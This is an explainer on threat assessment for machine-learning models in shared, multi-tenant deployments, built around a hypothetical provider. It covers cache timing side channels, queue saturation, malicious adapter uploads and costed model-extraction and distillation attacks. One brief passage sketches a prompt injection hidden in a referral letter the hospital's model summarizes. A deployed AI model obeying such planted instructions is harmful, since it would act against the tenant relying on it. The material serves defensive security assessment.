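# Assessing the threat of adversarial attacks on machine-learning models in shared, orchestrated deployments

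## What a shared model deployment consists of and how a model in it can be attacked

In a shared model deployment, one provider runs a machine-learning model for many customers on common hardware and software. Customers send requests over a network interface (an API) and receive answers, usually without seeing the machines or each other. Each customer is a *tenant*, meaning that its requests or models share hardware or software with those of other customers. The model is often a large language model, which reads text and continues it one *token* (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time.

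An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model give wrong answers, reveal private information, or stop serving people properly. Someone attacking a standalone model can do little except choose its inputs or tamper with its training data. In a shared deployment, an attacker can also spy on other tenants, slow them down, or attack any of the software between the customer and the model. Assessing the threat means working out which attacks could succeed in a particular deployment, how much harm they would do, and what to change.

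The example here is a hypothetical provider, and all figures about it are invented. The provider runs one language model on shared graphics processors (GPUs). A hospital uses the model to summarize patient notes, a law firm uses it to review contracts, and any developer can open an account without speaking to anyone. These customers, called tenants, can upload *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that fit the model to a task.

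### The path of one request

Suppose the hospital sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens. The first 1,600 are instructions that the hospital puts in front of every request, and the last 400 are one patient's notes.

The prompt first reaches the *gateway*, the entry point that authenticates requests, applies limits and routes them to models. Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025) describes a scheme in which the customer requests a model by its public name and the gateway maps that name to a pool of servers. Each server in the pool runs a *replica*, one copy of the model server, and a router picks one. On the commercial platform described in *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), the router shortlists the least loaded replicas and picks the one likely to have the most reusable work in memory. Which replica receives the hospital's prompt therefore depends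 partly on other customers' traffic.

On the replica, an *inference engine* takes over. This is the software that runs the model and answers requests; vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source ones. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces the steps through vLLM's code as of August 2025:

1. The engine turns the prompt into tokens, gives the request an identifier and puts it in a waiting queue.
2. A scheduler picks the work for the next round. It provides first for requests already in progress, then admits waiting ones as far as memory and a limit on tokens per round allow.
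3. The model runs once over the whole batch and yields the next token for each request that is ready for one.
4. The engine appends each token to its request and checks whether the answer is complete. If it is, the engine frees the memory. If not, the request goes into the next round.

The hospital's request begins with *prefill*, in which the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The delay up to that point is the *time to first token*. The model then generates the remaining tokens one per round, in a phase called *decode*.

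The third step matters for security because the engine joins all requests in the batch into one long sequence, using position indices and masks to restrict each request to its own tokens. The patient's notes and a developer's test prompt go through the GPU in the same operation, and only those indices and masks keep them separate.

### The cache

For every token it processes, the model computes two vectors per layer, a key and a value, and it needs them again for every later token. The engine keeps them in the *KV cache*, stored intermediate results that spare the model from reprocessing earlier text. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default. In a standard model, the size of a block in one layer is

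2 × 16 × (key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number)

where the 2 stands for key and value, and the heads are the parallel parts of the attention mechanism. With 8 heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, that comes to 64 KiB. A model with 32 such layers needs 2 MiB per block, so the hospital's prompt fills 125 blocks, or 250 MiB, before the answer has even started. Longer texts cost far more: *Vesta* (2026) gives 10 GB for a single request of 64,000 tokens on one model, Hy3. Cache memory, then, is scarce, and all tenants on a replica draw on the same pool. When the pool runs dry, the scheduler either makes newcomers wait or interrupts a running request and recomputes it later.

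*Prefix caching* is the reuse of the KV cache between requests that begin with the same text. If the hospital's instructions are already in memory, the engine reuses their 100 blocks and computes only the 25 for the patient's notes. To find a match, vLLM computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each full block from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so a block matches only if all the text before it matches too. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that when a request ends, its blocks become free but can still be matched until the engine needs the space, with the least recently used blocks removed first. The hospital's intermediate results can therefore stay in memory after its request ends. Because a match shortens the time to first token, an observer can infer something about what is in the cache from the delay. This is a *side channel*, which reveals information through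 a by-product of computation, such as response time, rather than through the output itself.

### What runs around the engine

Three more components control where and when all this happens, and they are easy to confuse because two of them are called "orchestrator".

The *autoscaler* adds and removes replicas according to measured load. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) treats the standard Kubernetes autoscaler as the reactive baseline, since it responds after the load has changed. This delay is a problem for language models because a service that starts from zero replicas needs tens of seconds to minutes to load the weights. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the number of replicas depended on the volume of tokens, not just the number of requests, so a few tenants sending very long prompts can affect it more than many tenants sending short ones. A new replica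 starts with an empty cache unless the provider keeps a shared cache elsewhere.

The *container orchestrator* assigns the deployment's programs to machines, and starts and restarts them. Kubernetes is the industry standard. The orchestrator doesn't normally handle prompts, but whoever controls it controls every replica, including the hospital's share of each.

The *workflow orchestrator* sequences a model's calls to tools, data sources and other models. When a lawyer asks the law firm's assistant about a contract, the orchestrator might search a document store, add the passages it finds to the prompt, call the model, and pass the result to a second tool. One question can therefore lead to many requests. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) ran a research assistant on 50 tasks and counted an average of 39.5 model calls per task.

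### What each kind of sharing saves

Sharing hardware reduces the time GPUs sit idle. Nixon and colleagues analyzed a year of traffic, comprising 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models. Many of the models received only sparse traffic, in busy and quiet spells that tended to persist. Two models whose busy spells fall at different times could share a GPU. The provider can divide the GPU into fixed hardware partitions, each with its own share of the memory, or let several programs run on it at once. According to Noor and colleagues, partitions isolate well but adapt slowly to changing load, while simultaneous programs use the chip more fully but compete for its caches and memory controllers. Adapters allow further sharing because thousands of customized models can use one set of base weights.

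Batching requests saves memory traffic because the GPU must read all the model's weights at each decode step, and one read can produce a token for every request in the batch. Early systems waited for a whole batch to finish before admitting new requests, so a short request could be held up by a long one. *Continuous batching* removes this wait by letting requests join and leave at any generation step. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) credits an engine called Orca with pioneering the method. vLLM's block-based memory then let more requests fit into a batch, and Noor and colleagues report that this raised throughput two to four times at the same latency.

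Sharing the cache reduces prefill computation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, calculated from Alibaba's production traces that a cache of unlimited size would supply 62% of the needed blocks for consumer services and 54% for business customers calling the API. Real caches have limited space and supply a smaller share.

The benefit of sharing a cache between tenants depends on whose blocks get reused. In the same traces, hits between different users were rare, because most customers write their own instructions and then repeat them. A provider with similar traffic could stop sharing the cache between tenants and keep most of the saving. This may not hold for other traffic. Chen and colleagues found similar potential hit rates for a set of document-search requests (71%) and a set of chats (74%), but the document-search hits came mostly from text that recurs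 across sessions, while the chat hits came mostly from each conversation's own history. If the recurring documents appear in different tenants' sessions, separating the cache would lose more of the saving.

### The classical attacks on models

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on systems built from several models. It separates *algorithmic* attacks, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from *system* attacks, which target the software and hardware underneath. The first four attacks below are algorithmic and work just as well on a model that runs alone.

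In an *evasion* attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that the model's output is wrong. If the law firm uses the model to flag unfair clauses, for example, the other side could reword a clause until the model no longer flags it, even though a lawyer would still read the same obligation in it.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data, either to make the model worse in general or to steer particular answers. One wrong dosage in a public set of medical questions would be enough if the hospital trains its adapter on that set.

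*Model extraction* means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. A developer could send the service a hundred thousand contract questions and train a cheaper model on the answers. If the developer can access the law firm's adapter, it may be the better target because it holds the firm's own expertise.

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, someone with a copy of a discharge letter might check whether the hospital's adapter assigns its wording an unusually high probability. A positive result would suggest that the person named in the letter was a patient there. The attack applies only to training data. To learn what another tenant is currently asking, an attacker needs something shared, such as a cache.

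*Latency attacks* use inputs that make the model compute for as long as possible, typically by keeping it from producing the token that ends an answer. A simple example is a prompt that makes the model write an endless list. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that such requests only slightly slowed other users of a vLLM server with a batch size of 16. When hostile requests made up 50 to 75% of the load, other users' time to first token rose by about 3 to 5.7%, and their time per output token by roughly 7%. With continuous batching, an endless request occupies one place in the batch while other requests keep moving through the rest, so most of the delay falls on the attacker. This protection lasts only while cache memory is free, and the same paper presents an attack that fills it.

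### Threat, vulnerability and risk

People often use "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" interchangeably, but the differences matter when ranking a list. A *threat* is something harmful that someone could try to bring about, such as a developer with an account learning what the hospital is asking. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that would let it happen, such as a prefix cache that all tenants share and whose hits anyone can time. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be for a particular deployment and set of tenants.

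The same threat can pose a very different risk in a different deployment. Suppose the hospital runs the same model on its own GPUs, for its staff alone. This removes the curious developer and any stranger who could fill the cache. Poisoned training data remains as dangerous as before. Some risks increase, because the hospital's own administrators now have privileged access to the machines and the hospital must secure the server room itself. Moving the model changes who has each level of access that Banerjee and colleagues use to rank attackers: remote use of the service, privileged control of its software, access to hardware measurements, and physical possession of the hardware.

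An engine's settings also affect how well it keeps tenants' prompts private. vLLM lets each request carry a *cache salt*, a value that enters the first block's hash so that only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks. A provider that doesn't give each tenant its own salt exposes the hospital's cached prompts to timing by other tenants, even if it runs the same model and engine as a provider that does. Another setting is the hash function. According to vLLM's documentation, the faster, non-cryptographic options raise the theoretical risk of two different texts getting the same hash, which could leak private information between tenants.

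The engine itself may also be faulty. Brachfeld (2026) reports that researchers led from the University of Maryland tested vLLM and SGLang with many valid, overlapping requests and found 16 vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten of them, and four have a CVE, the public identifier of a software vulnerability. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. Such a fault could show a nurse the wrong patient's notes on the hospital's own server, or show them to a stranger on the shared service.

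### The steps of an assessment

An assessment has to start from the deployment, then, and not from the model. It proceeds in six steps:

1. Map the system. This produces a diagram of components and data flows that marks each *trust boundary* (a place where data or control passes between parties with different rights), and a first *threat register*, the list of identified threats with the preconditions, affected assets, score and owner of each.
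2. Judge each threat. The product is a reasoned verdict on its *feasibility*, meaning how far a given attacker meets the conditions that the attack needs in this deployment, and on the harm if it succeeds.
3. Rank the threats for the architecture and the tenants at hand. The register now has scores and an order.
4. Monitor for the threats near the top. This yields signals, alarm levels and a record of incidents.
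5. Change the controls. The results are new settings, tests showing that they work, and a statement of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place.
6. Repeat. Each round produces a revised register and a list of the changes that should trigger the next one, such as a new engine version or a new kind of tenant.

The last step is the easiest to skip, but changes in traffic alone are a reason to do it. Over the twelve months that Nixon and colleagues recorded, the number of models active on a given day grew from fewer than 100 to more than 400 at its peak. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to under one hundred, so a limit on answer length that made sense in the first month would have suited few of the requests in the last.

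## Mapping the system and listing the threats

Mapping the system, the first step of an assessment, consists of six tasks:

1. List the assets, meaning the data, models and capacity whose loss would hurt someone.
2. Draw the data flows, including files and control signals as well as prompts and answers.
3. Mark every trust boundary that a flow crosses.
4. Describe the attackers by the access they start with and what they want.
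5. Examine each crossing for each kind of threat.
6. Write each threat into the register with its preconditions.

### The example provider

The hypothetical provider has the following setup, again with invented figures.

| Part | Setup |
|---|---|
| Model | One language model, whose cache needs 2 MiB per block of 16 tokens |
| Replicas | Six on a normal day; the autoscaler can go down to four or up to twelve, and a new replica takes three minutes to start |
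| Cache | 40 GiB per replica, with prefix caching on and no cache salts |
| Gateway | Each developer account can send 60 requests a minute and have 20 open at once; a prompt can have up to 32,000 tokens; no limit on total tokens |
| Adapters | Any tenant can upload one, and the shared replicas load it; only the uploader's account can call it |
| Hospital | 400 clinicians behind one API key; patient notes go to the base model, discharge letters to the hospital's adapter |
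| Law firm | 60 lawyers; every request uses the firm's adapter and comes from a workflow orchestrator that the firm runs itself |
| Developers | 900 accounts, each opened with an email address and a payment card; one belongs to a reseller |
| Staff | Four engineers with full rights over the container orchestrator |

### Assets and data flows

Banerjee and colleagues name four groups of secrets in systems like this one: training data, the models themselves (including private adapters), databases that models retrieve from, and the data that users send. For the provider, these are the hospital's training records, the base model, both customers' adapters, the law firm's documents and everyone's prompts. The provider also has to add its GPU capacity, since anyone can use it up even though it can't be stolen.

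*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) instead sorts assets by level: data, software, storage, system and network. Checking each level turns up assets that a list of secrets leaves out, such as load balancers and the containers that programs run in. The paper also defines a function that takes an asset and a person or program and returns an access right, such as *none*, *read* or *write*. Filling in the right for every pair gives a table of who may do what with each asset.

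On a shared replica, such a table understates access. A developer's right to the hospital's cached prompts is *none*, but if the developer can time cache hits, they can learn a little of what *read* would reveal. For each pair, the assessor should therefore record both the right the provider granted and any further access the shared hardware allows.

Most people would draw the path of a prompt, but three other flows are easier to forget: customers send adapter files to the engine, replicas send load measurements to the autoscaler, and outside suppliers provide new versions of the engine.

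### Trust boundaries

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, assessed a healthcare assistant made up of a web application, a platform with patient records, a workflow orchestrator, a language model and outside tools. They marked eight boundaries and treated every flow across one as a possible route for an attack. The example provider has six crossings to examine:

| Crossing | What passes | Why it matters |
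|---|---|---|
| Customer to gateway | Prompts and API keys | Anyone with a payment card can send them |
| Gateway to replica | All tenants' requests | The replica has no check of its own on who sent a request |
| Tenant to tenant inside a replica | A shared batch, cache and queue | Strangers use the same memory |
| Adapter store to engine | Customers' files | A stranger's file enters the program that handles everyone's prompts |
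| Replica to autoscaler | Load measurements | Tenants' traffic determines how many replicas the provider pays for |
| Staff and suppliers to container orchestrator | Commands, engine versions, model weights | Whoever controls these controls every replica |

An ordinary diagram doesn't show the tenant-to-tenant crossing, because the hospital's requests and a developer's requests follow the same arrows into and out of the replica. It helps to draw the replica as a box with one lane per tenant and mark everything the lanes share.

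### Five attackers

Attackers differ mainly in which preconditions they already meet when they start.

The *paying tenant* has a valid key and can send any text, time the answers and upload an adapter. Tidjon and Khomh call this a black-box position, because the attacker sees inputs and outputs but not the training data or the model's code. If the provider uses an open-source engine, the tenant can study a copy of it. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that systems that rely on the same model share its vulnerabilities, so the tenant can also use an account to look for weaknesses in other people's applications. A developer who finds wording that makes the base model ignore its instructions could put that wording in a referral letter that the hospital will later summarize.

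The *reseller* sends its own customers' requests through a single account. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, asks whether a customer can act as a "presentation layer" on top of the service and whether the provider can revoke access promptly. Revoking a reseller's key is a hard decision because it may cut off hundreds of honest people along with one attacker. The reseller may also be the attacker. It pays for every query, and MITRE's *Extract AI Model* lists avoiding such fees as a reason to copy a model.

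A *thief of credentials* who has the hospital's key is hard to tell apart from its 400 clinicians. The thief can access everything the key opens, including the hospital's adapter. Per-tenant cache salts wouldn't help, because the gateway would give the thief the hospital's salt.

The *insider* could be one of the four engineers, who can read a replica's memory or replace an adapter without having to time responses. Controls aimed at tenants do not stop this person, so the assessor should note which controls an insider can bypass. A curious nurse is an insider at the hospital but not at the provider, because the nurse's queries reach the provider's gateway as ordinary requests with a valid key.

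The *automated attacker* is a program that opens accounts and sends requests with little human direction. It can spread its work over many accounts, which weakens per-account limits. AI agents may lower the skill an attack requires by taking over its technical steps. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for its ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on computer systems, list an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, though one breach isn't enough to determine how much skill the AI replaced.

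### Examining each element with STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist that comes from Microsoft, and its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat. The assessor goes through all six for each element of the diagram. For one of the provider's replicas, the questions look like this:

| Kind of threat | Question about the replica |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | Can a program other than the gateway send requests in the hospital's name? |
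| Tampering (changing data or code) | Can someone alter the weights or adapters that the replica loads? |
| Repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove) | Can a tenant deny having sent a request because the replica's records don't include the account? |
| Information disclosure | Can a tenant learn from timing or misdirected answers what another tenant sent? |
| Denial of service | Can one tenant's requests hold up everyone else's? |
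| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights that nobody granted) | Can an uploaded adapter make the engine run its author's code? |

Repudiation matters because, without a record of which account sent each request, the provider can't find out afterwards who caused a slowdown.

Copying a model through its answers fits STRIDE badly. The closest category is information disclosure, but each answer goes to a customer who paid for it, and the harm comes from all the answers combined. An assessor who checks one flow at a time will therefore find nothing wrong.

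### What the catalogues add

STRIDE lists kinds of harm but not the methods of causing it. Public catalogues list those methods, and the assessor should note which edition of each catalogue the register uses.

MITRE's ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, grouped by *tactic* (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and *technique* (how the attacker does it). It is useful for the stages before the first hostile request. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) matches ATLAS tactics to the phases of building and running models, and describes attackers who begin by reading an organization's papers and technical blogs. If the provider's blog names its engine and version, an attacker knows which bugs to look up.

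ATLAS changes quickly. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that releases are now monthly and that users can filter techniques by maturity, the level of evidence that each one works. A technique rated "feasible" has worked in a research setting but may not work against this provider.

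The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications comes from a large open community of security practitioners. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order:

1. Prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions)
2. Sensitive information disclosure
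3. Excessive agency (more permissions or autonomy than a system needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The OWASP list counts adapters as part of the supply chain. Its ninth category, which is about document search, includes cases in which one customer infers something about another's documents even though authentication works. An assessor can check the KV cache for the same kind of leak. Model copying has no category of its own. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft, and the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories in a different order.

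OWASP tested the new ranking against thousands of real incidents, so it is based on more than expert opinion. But incident records include only what somebody noticed. An attacker who times a cache sends ordinary requests and breaks nothing, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One half of the taxonomy covers predictive AI and the other covers generative AI. A provider of a language model needs both halves, because the index lists model extraction and energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI. NIST announced in June 2025 that a page of the index contains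 an error, so it is worth checking an attack's identifier against the chapter that describes it.

The taxonomy also leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker. For example, the mixed-up sessions that Brachfeld reported were discovered under valid requests. The provider should still register such faults, because the hospital's patients lose their privacy whether or not anyone intended it.

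Microsoft's guidance is still dated November 2019, and many of its examples involve image recognition and spam filters. Its review questions are less outdated, and cover who supplies the training data, who has access to the interface, and how the provider would recover if a customer turned out to be malicious.

### Where to start

An assessor could build the list from the assets, from a catalogue or from the attackers' goals.

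Starting from assets works well for things that the provider knows it owns. Listing the law firm's adapter, for example, prompts the analyst to ask who could copy it. But few people would list response times as an asset, so an analyst who works only from an asset list may never consider the cache.

A catalogue is faster, and its shared names let organizations compare findings, but it contains only attacks that someone has already recorded. Tidjon and Khomh drew on 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and research papers, and found techniques that ATLAS lacked at the time. ATLAS has grown a great deal since then, and monthly releases should shorten the delay in adding new attacks but won't eliminate it.

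Nagaraja and Bahsi work backwards from three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and disrupting access. They split each route to a goal into preconditions, execution and impact. To leak records, for example, an attacker might have to gain control of the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, before injecting a prompt. They draw these routes as attack-defence trees, which are also useful for choosing controls. The method can show ordinary break-ins and attacks on the model as steps in the same route, whereas a flat list keeps them separate. But analysts can only use it to find routes to goals they have listed. Copying the model isn't one of the goals here, because it harms the provider and all three concern the hospital and its patients.

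For a shared deployment, it is probably best to start with assets and flows, then write separate goals for the hospital, the law firm and the provider, and finally use the catalogues to look for gaps. An assessor who starts with a catalogue may stop once every heading has an entry. Nagaraja and Bahsi also combined approaches, since their trees reuse threats they had found with STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list.

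### The first register

Tidjon and Khomh write an attack as a set of premises above a line and the attacker's goal below it. The attacker can reach the goal when all the premises hold. This form suits a register because it lists the conditions the provider could change, and making any one of them false blocks that route. The provider's first register has four entries, and their scores stay blank until the ranking.

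| Threat | Preconditions | Affected assets | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying through the API | A valid account; enough queries within the limits; answers good enough to train on | Base model; a customer's adapter if the attacker has that customer's key | Gateway team |
| 2. Timing leakage through the cache | Tenants share cached blocks; both requests use the same weights and reach the same replica; the blocks are still in memory; the attacker can guess the text from its beginning and tell a hit from a miss | The hospital's prompts to the base model | Engine team |
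| 3. Scheduler saturation | No limit on total tokens; all tenants wait in one queue; load grows faster than new replicas start | Every tenant's access; the provider's GPU budget | Platform team |
| 4. Compromise through an uploaded adapter | Anyone can upload; loading a file can run code or trigger a flaw; the engine can reach other tenants' data | Everything on the replica | None yet |

The provider's limits do little to prevent copying. At 60 requests a minute, one developer account could send a hundred thousand contract questions in about 28 hours.

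Developers can't use the timing attack on the law firm's prompts. Cached results depend on the weights that produced them, so a request to the base model can't reuse blocks from the firm's adapter, and developers can't call that adapter. The hospital's patient notes do go to the base model, but matching starts from the beginning of a prompt, so a developer would have to know or guess the hospital's 1,600 tokens of instructions before testing anything about a patient. The assessor therefore needs to find out how secret those instructions are. If the hospital copied them from a public template, a developer could find or guess them much more easily.

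The map allows a rough estimate of how many accounts saturation would take. A replica's 40 GiB holds 20,480 blocks, and a 32,000-token prompt needs 2,000, so ten different prompts of that length nearly fill it. One account can have twenty requests open at once. If the router spread them evenly, three accounts could fill all six replicas well before a new one had started. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the previous edition, describes attacks that make a service unavailable and attacks that run up its costs. Saturation could do both, because the autoscaler might respond by adding six more replicas at the provider's expense.

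The severity of the adapter entry depends on the file format. Tidjon and Khomh examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and named *pickle* among the dependencies behind the most severe vulnerabilities. Pickle is a Python tool for saving objects to files, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. If the provider accepts adapters in that format, the second precondition already holds.

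### How listings fail

An assessor can fill in a register carefully and still miss most of what matters in a shared deployment. This happens in three common ways, each of which leaves a sign a reviewer can look for.

Sometimes the assessor examines the model without its serving software. Such a study would miss the attack that Banerjee and colleagues describe. A prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug makes the machine access the same memory repeatedly, and this flips bits in neighbouring memory that holds the model's weights. The model then gives wrong answers. A specialist in prompts, libraries or memory would see only one part of this attack. A threat register that doesn't mention the engine, the router or the cache is a sign that the assessor has left out the serving software. A reviewer can also imagine moving the model to a private server with a single user. If every entry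 in the register would stay the same, the assessor has listed the threats to a model and not to this deployment.

Another mistake is to consider requests one at a time. Each request in the copying, timing and saturation entries is legitimate on its own. Copying takes thousands of requests, saturation takes many at once, and timing leakage takes two from different tenants. The engine may also mix up answers only when requests overlap, which is why this fault needs concurrency testing. The sign of this mistake is that none of the listed preconditions includes a number of requests, a length of time or a second tenant.

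Finally, a shared component may have no owner. The hospital owns the text behind its cached blocks, outside developers wrote the engine, and the provider's staff run it, so each could reasonably assume that someone else has decided about cache salts. Specialists can also refer a threat to each other without anyone taking responsibility for it. Marshall and colleagues treat membership inference as a privacy issue, not a security issue, which works only if the privacy team knows that it owns the threat. The obvious sign of a missing owner is an empty owner cell, but the cell may also name a team that lacks the rights to change the component, which is harder to notice.

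In the provider's register, only the adapter entry has no owner. The product team offers adapter uploads, the engine team wrote the code that loads the adapters, and the platform team runs the store that holds them. The provider assigns the entry to the platform team and authorizes it to switch uploads off.

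## Assessing abuse through the API: copying the model, probing it and using stolen access

Copying the model through the API, the first entry in the provider's register, requires only a valid account. With the same account, an attacker can also try to work out some of the model's parameters exactly, search for inputs that the model gets wrong, or test whether a record was in its training data. Because all of these attacks consist of ordinary requests, the assessor has to judge them by what each answer reveals, how many answers an attacker can collect, and what they cost.

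### What each kind of answer reveals

| The API returns | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| A label, such as "unfair clause" | Which side of the model's dividing line an input falls on |
| A score, such as "83% unfair" | How far the input is from that line, and whether a small change moves it closer |
| Log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens) | Measurements of the model's last layer, and a sign of whether it has seen a text before |
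| Generated text | Examples for training another model |
| Reasoning text (the steps a model writes out before its answer) | Examples that also show how to reach the answer |

A small model shows how much a score adds to a label. Suppose a bank judges loan applications by logistic regression, which multiplies ten facts about the applicant by ten weights, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability *p*. The model then satisfies

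ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀ + *b*

Someone who submits an application and sees *p* knows everything in this equation except the ten weights and *b*. Eleven suitable applications give eleven equations, enough to solve for the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang, Juels and colleagues used this method against Amazon's machine-learning service in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). If the bank returned only "approve" or "refuse", an attacker would need many more queries to locate the boundary between the two.

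In this invented example, the provider returns text and, on request, the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step of the answer. Customers can also make chosen tokens more or less likely. The provider charges $2 per million tokens, whether in prompts or answers.

### Recovering parameters

A language model has far too many parameters for anyone to solve for all of them this way, but its last layer is exposed. That layer computes

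*z* = *Wh*

where *h* is a list of *d* numbers that the model has derived from the prompt, *W* is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and *z* contains one raw score per token. Because *d* is much smaller than the vocabulary, every possible *z* lies in a space of only *d* dimensions. An attacker who collects more than *d* of these lists can count the dimensions, which reveals the model's width, and can then calculate *W* up to an unknown linear transformation.

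Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues extracted the final layer of two of OpenAI's older models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The attack took millions of very short queries but cost under $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

The attack works only if a customer can both see log-probabilities and adjust how likely tokens are, because otherwise the API reveals only the few most likely tokens. The provider allows both. If its model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, *W* contains about 524 million numbers. At five per request, reading them takes about 105 million requests. With ten tokens per request, that costs around $2,100, but a single developer account sending 60 requests a minute would need more than three years. Forty accounts would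 need a month. The attacker would get only one layer, which is not enough to run the model, so the attack isn't worthwhile unless the layer helps with another one. The provider can block it by refusing requests that use both options.

Hiding scores doesn't protect every model from being copied. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab, Hambitzer and colleagues recovered an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers using only the labels it returned. This result matters to a provider that serves small classifiers alongside its language model.

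### Copying by distillation

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. An attacker who distils somebody else's model gets a student that behaves like the original on the kinds of question asked, but doesn't get the original's parameters.

The number of answers needed to copy a model has been small for years. In 2023, Taori, Gulrajani, Zhang and colleagues trained *Alpaca* on 52,000 examples that they generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Later that year, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained this way picked up the original model's style but improved little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover.

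Reasoning text made the examples more valuable. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues collected reasoning from a Gemini model on about 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 of them. An existing open model trained on those 1,000 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a useful copy takes millions of queries. However, the result doesn't show that a thousand answers can copy a model from nothing, because the open model already had most of the necessary knowledge.

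Asking the provider's model a hundred thousand contract questions, at 3,000 tokens each, would cost $600. The resulting copy would be good at reviewing contracts and probably not much else, but that may be all a competitor wants. If anyone can download the provider's base model, nobody needs to copy it, and the adapters are the only models worth protecting.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying capabilities from its model, Claude. The company claimed on February 23 that they had generated over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It divided them as follows:

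| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers; rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Claude isn't commercially available in China. According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts and replace any account that gets banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

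The company says it identified each laboratory through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, sometimes with confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also fitted its published product plans. When the company released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that launches a better model or adapter should expect copying attempts from the first day, before it has learned what normal traffic looks like.

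These claims come from one company, which described its evidence but didn't publish the records behind it, and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations. OpenAI had also told a committee of Congress earlier in February that DeepSeek and others had been distilling its models, according to *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including all three laboratories, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called that accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method used worldwide, including by American firms, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce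 Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

The dispute is sharper over individual models. A White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The American agencies later repeated the claim about Fable. But in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that most of Moonshot's traffic went to Opus, a different model, and mentions an attempt on Fable only when discussing another laboratory, Zhipu.

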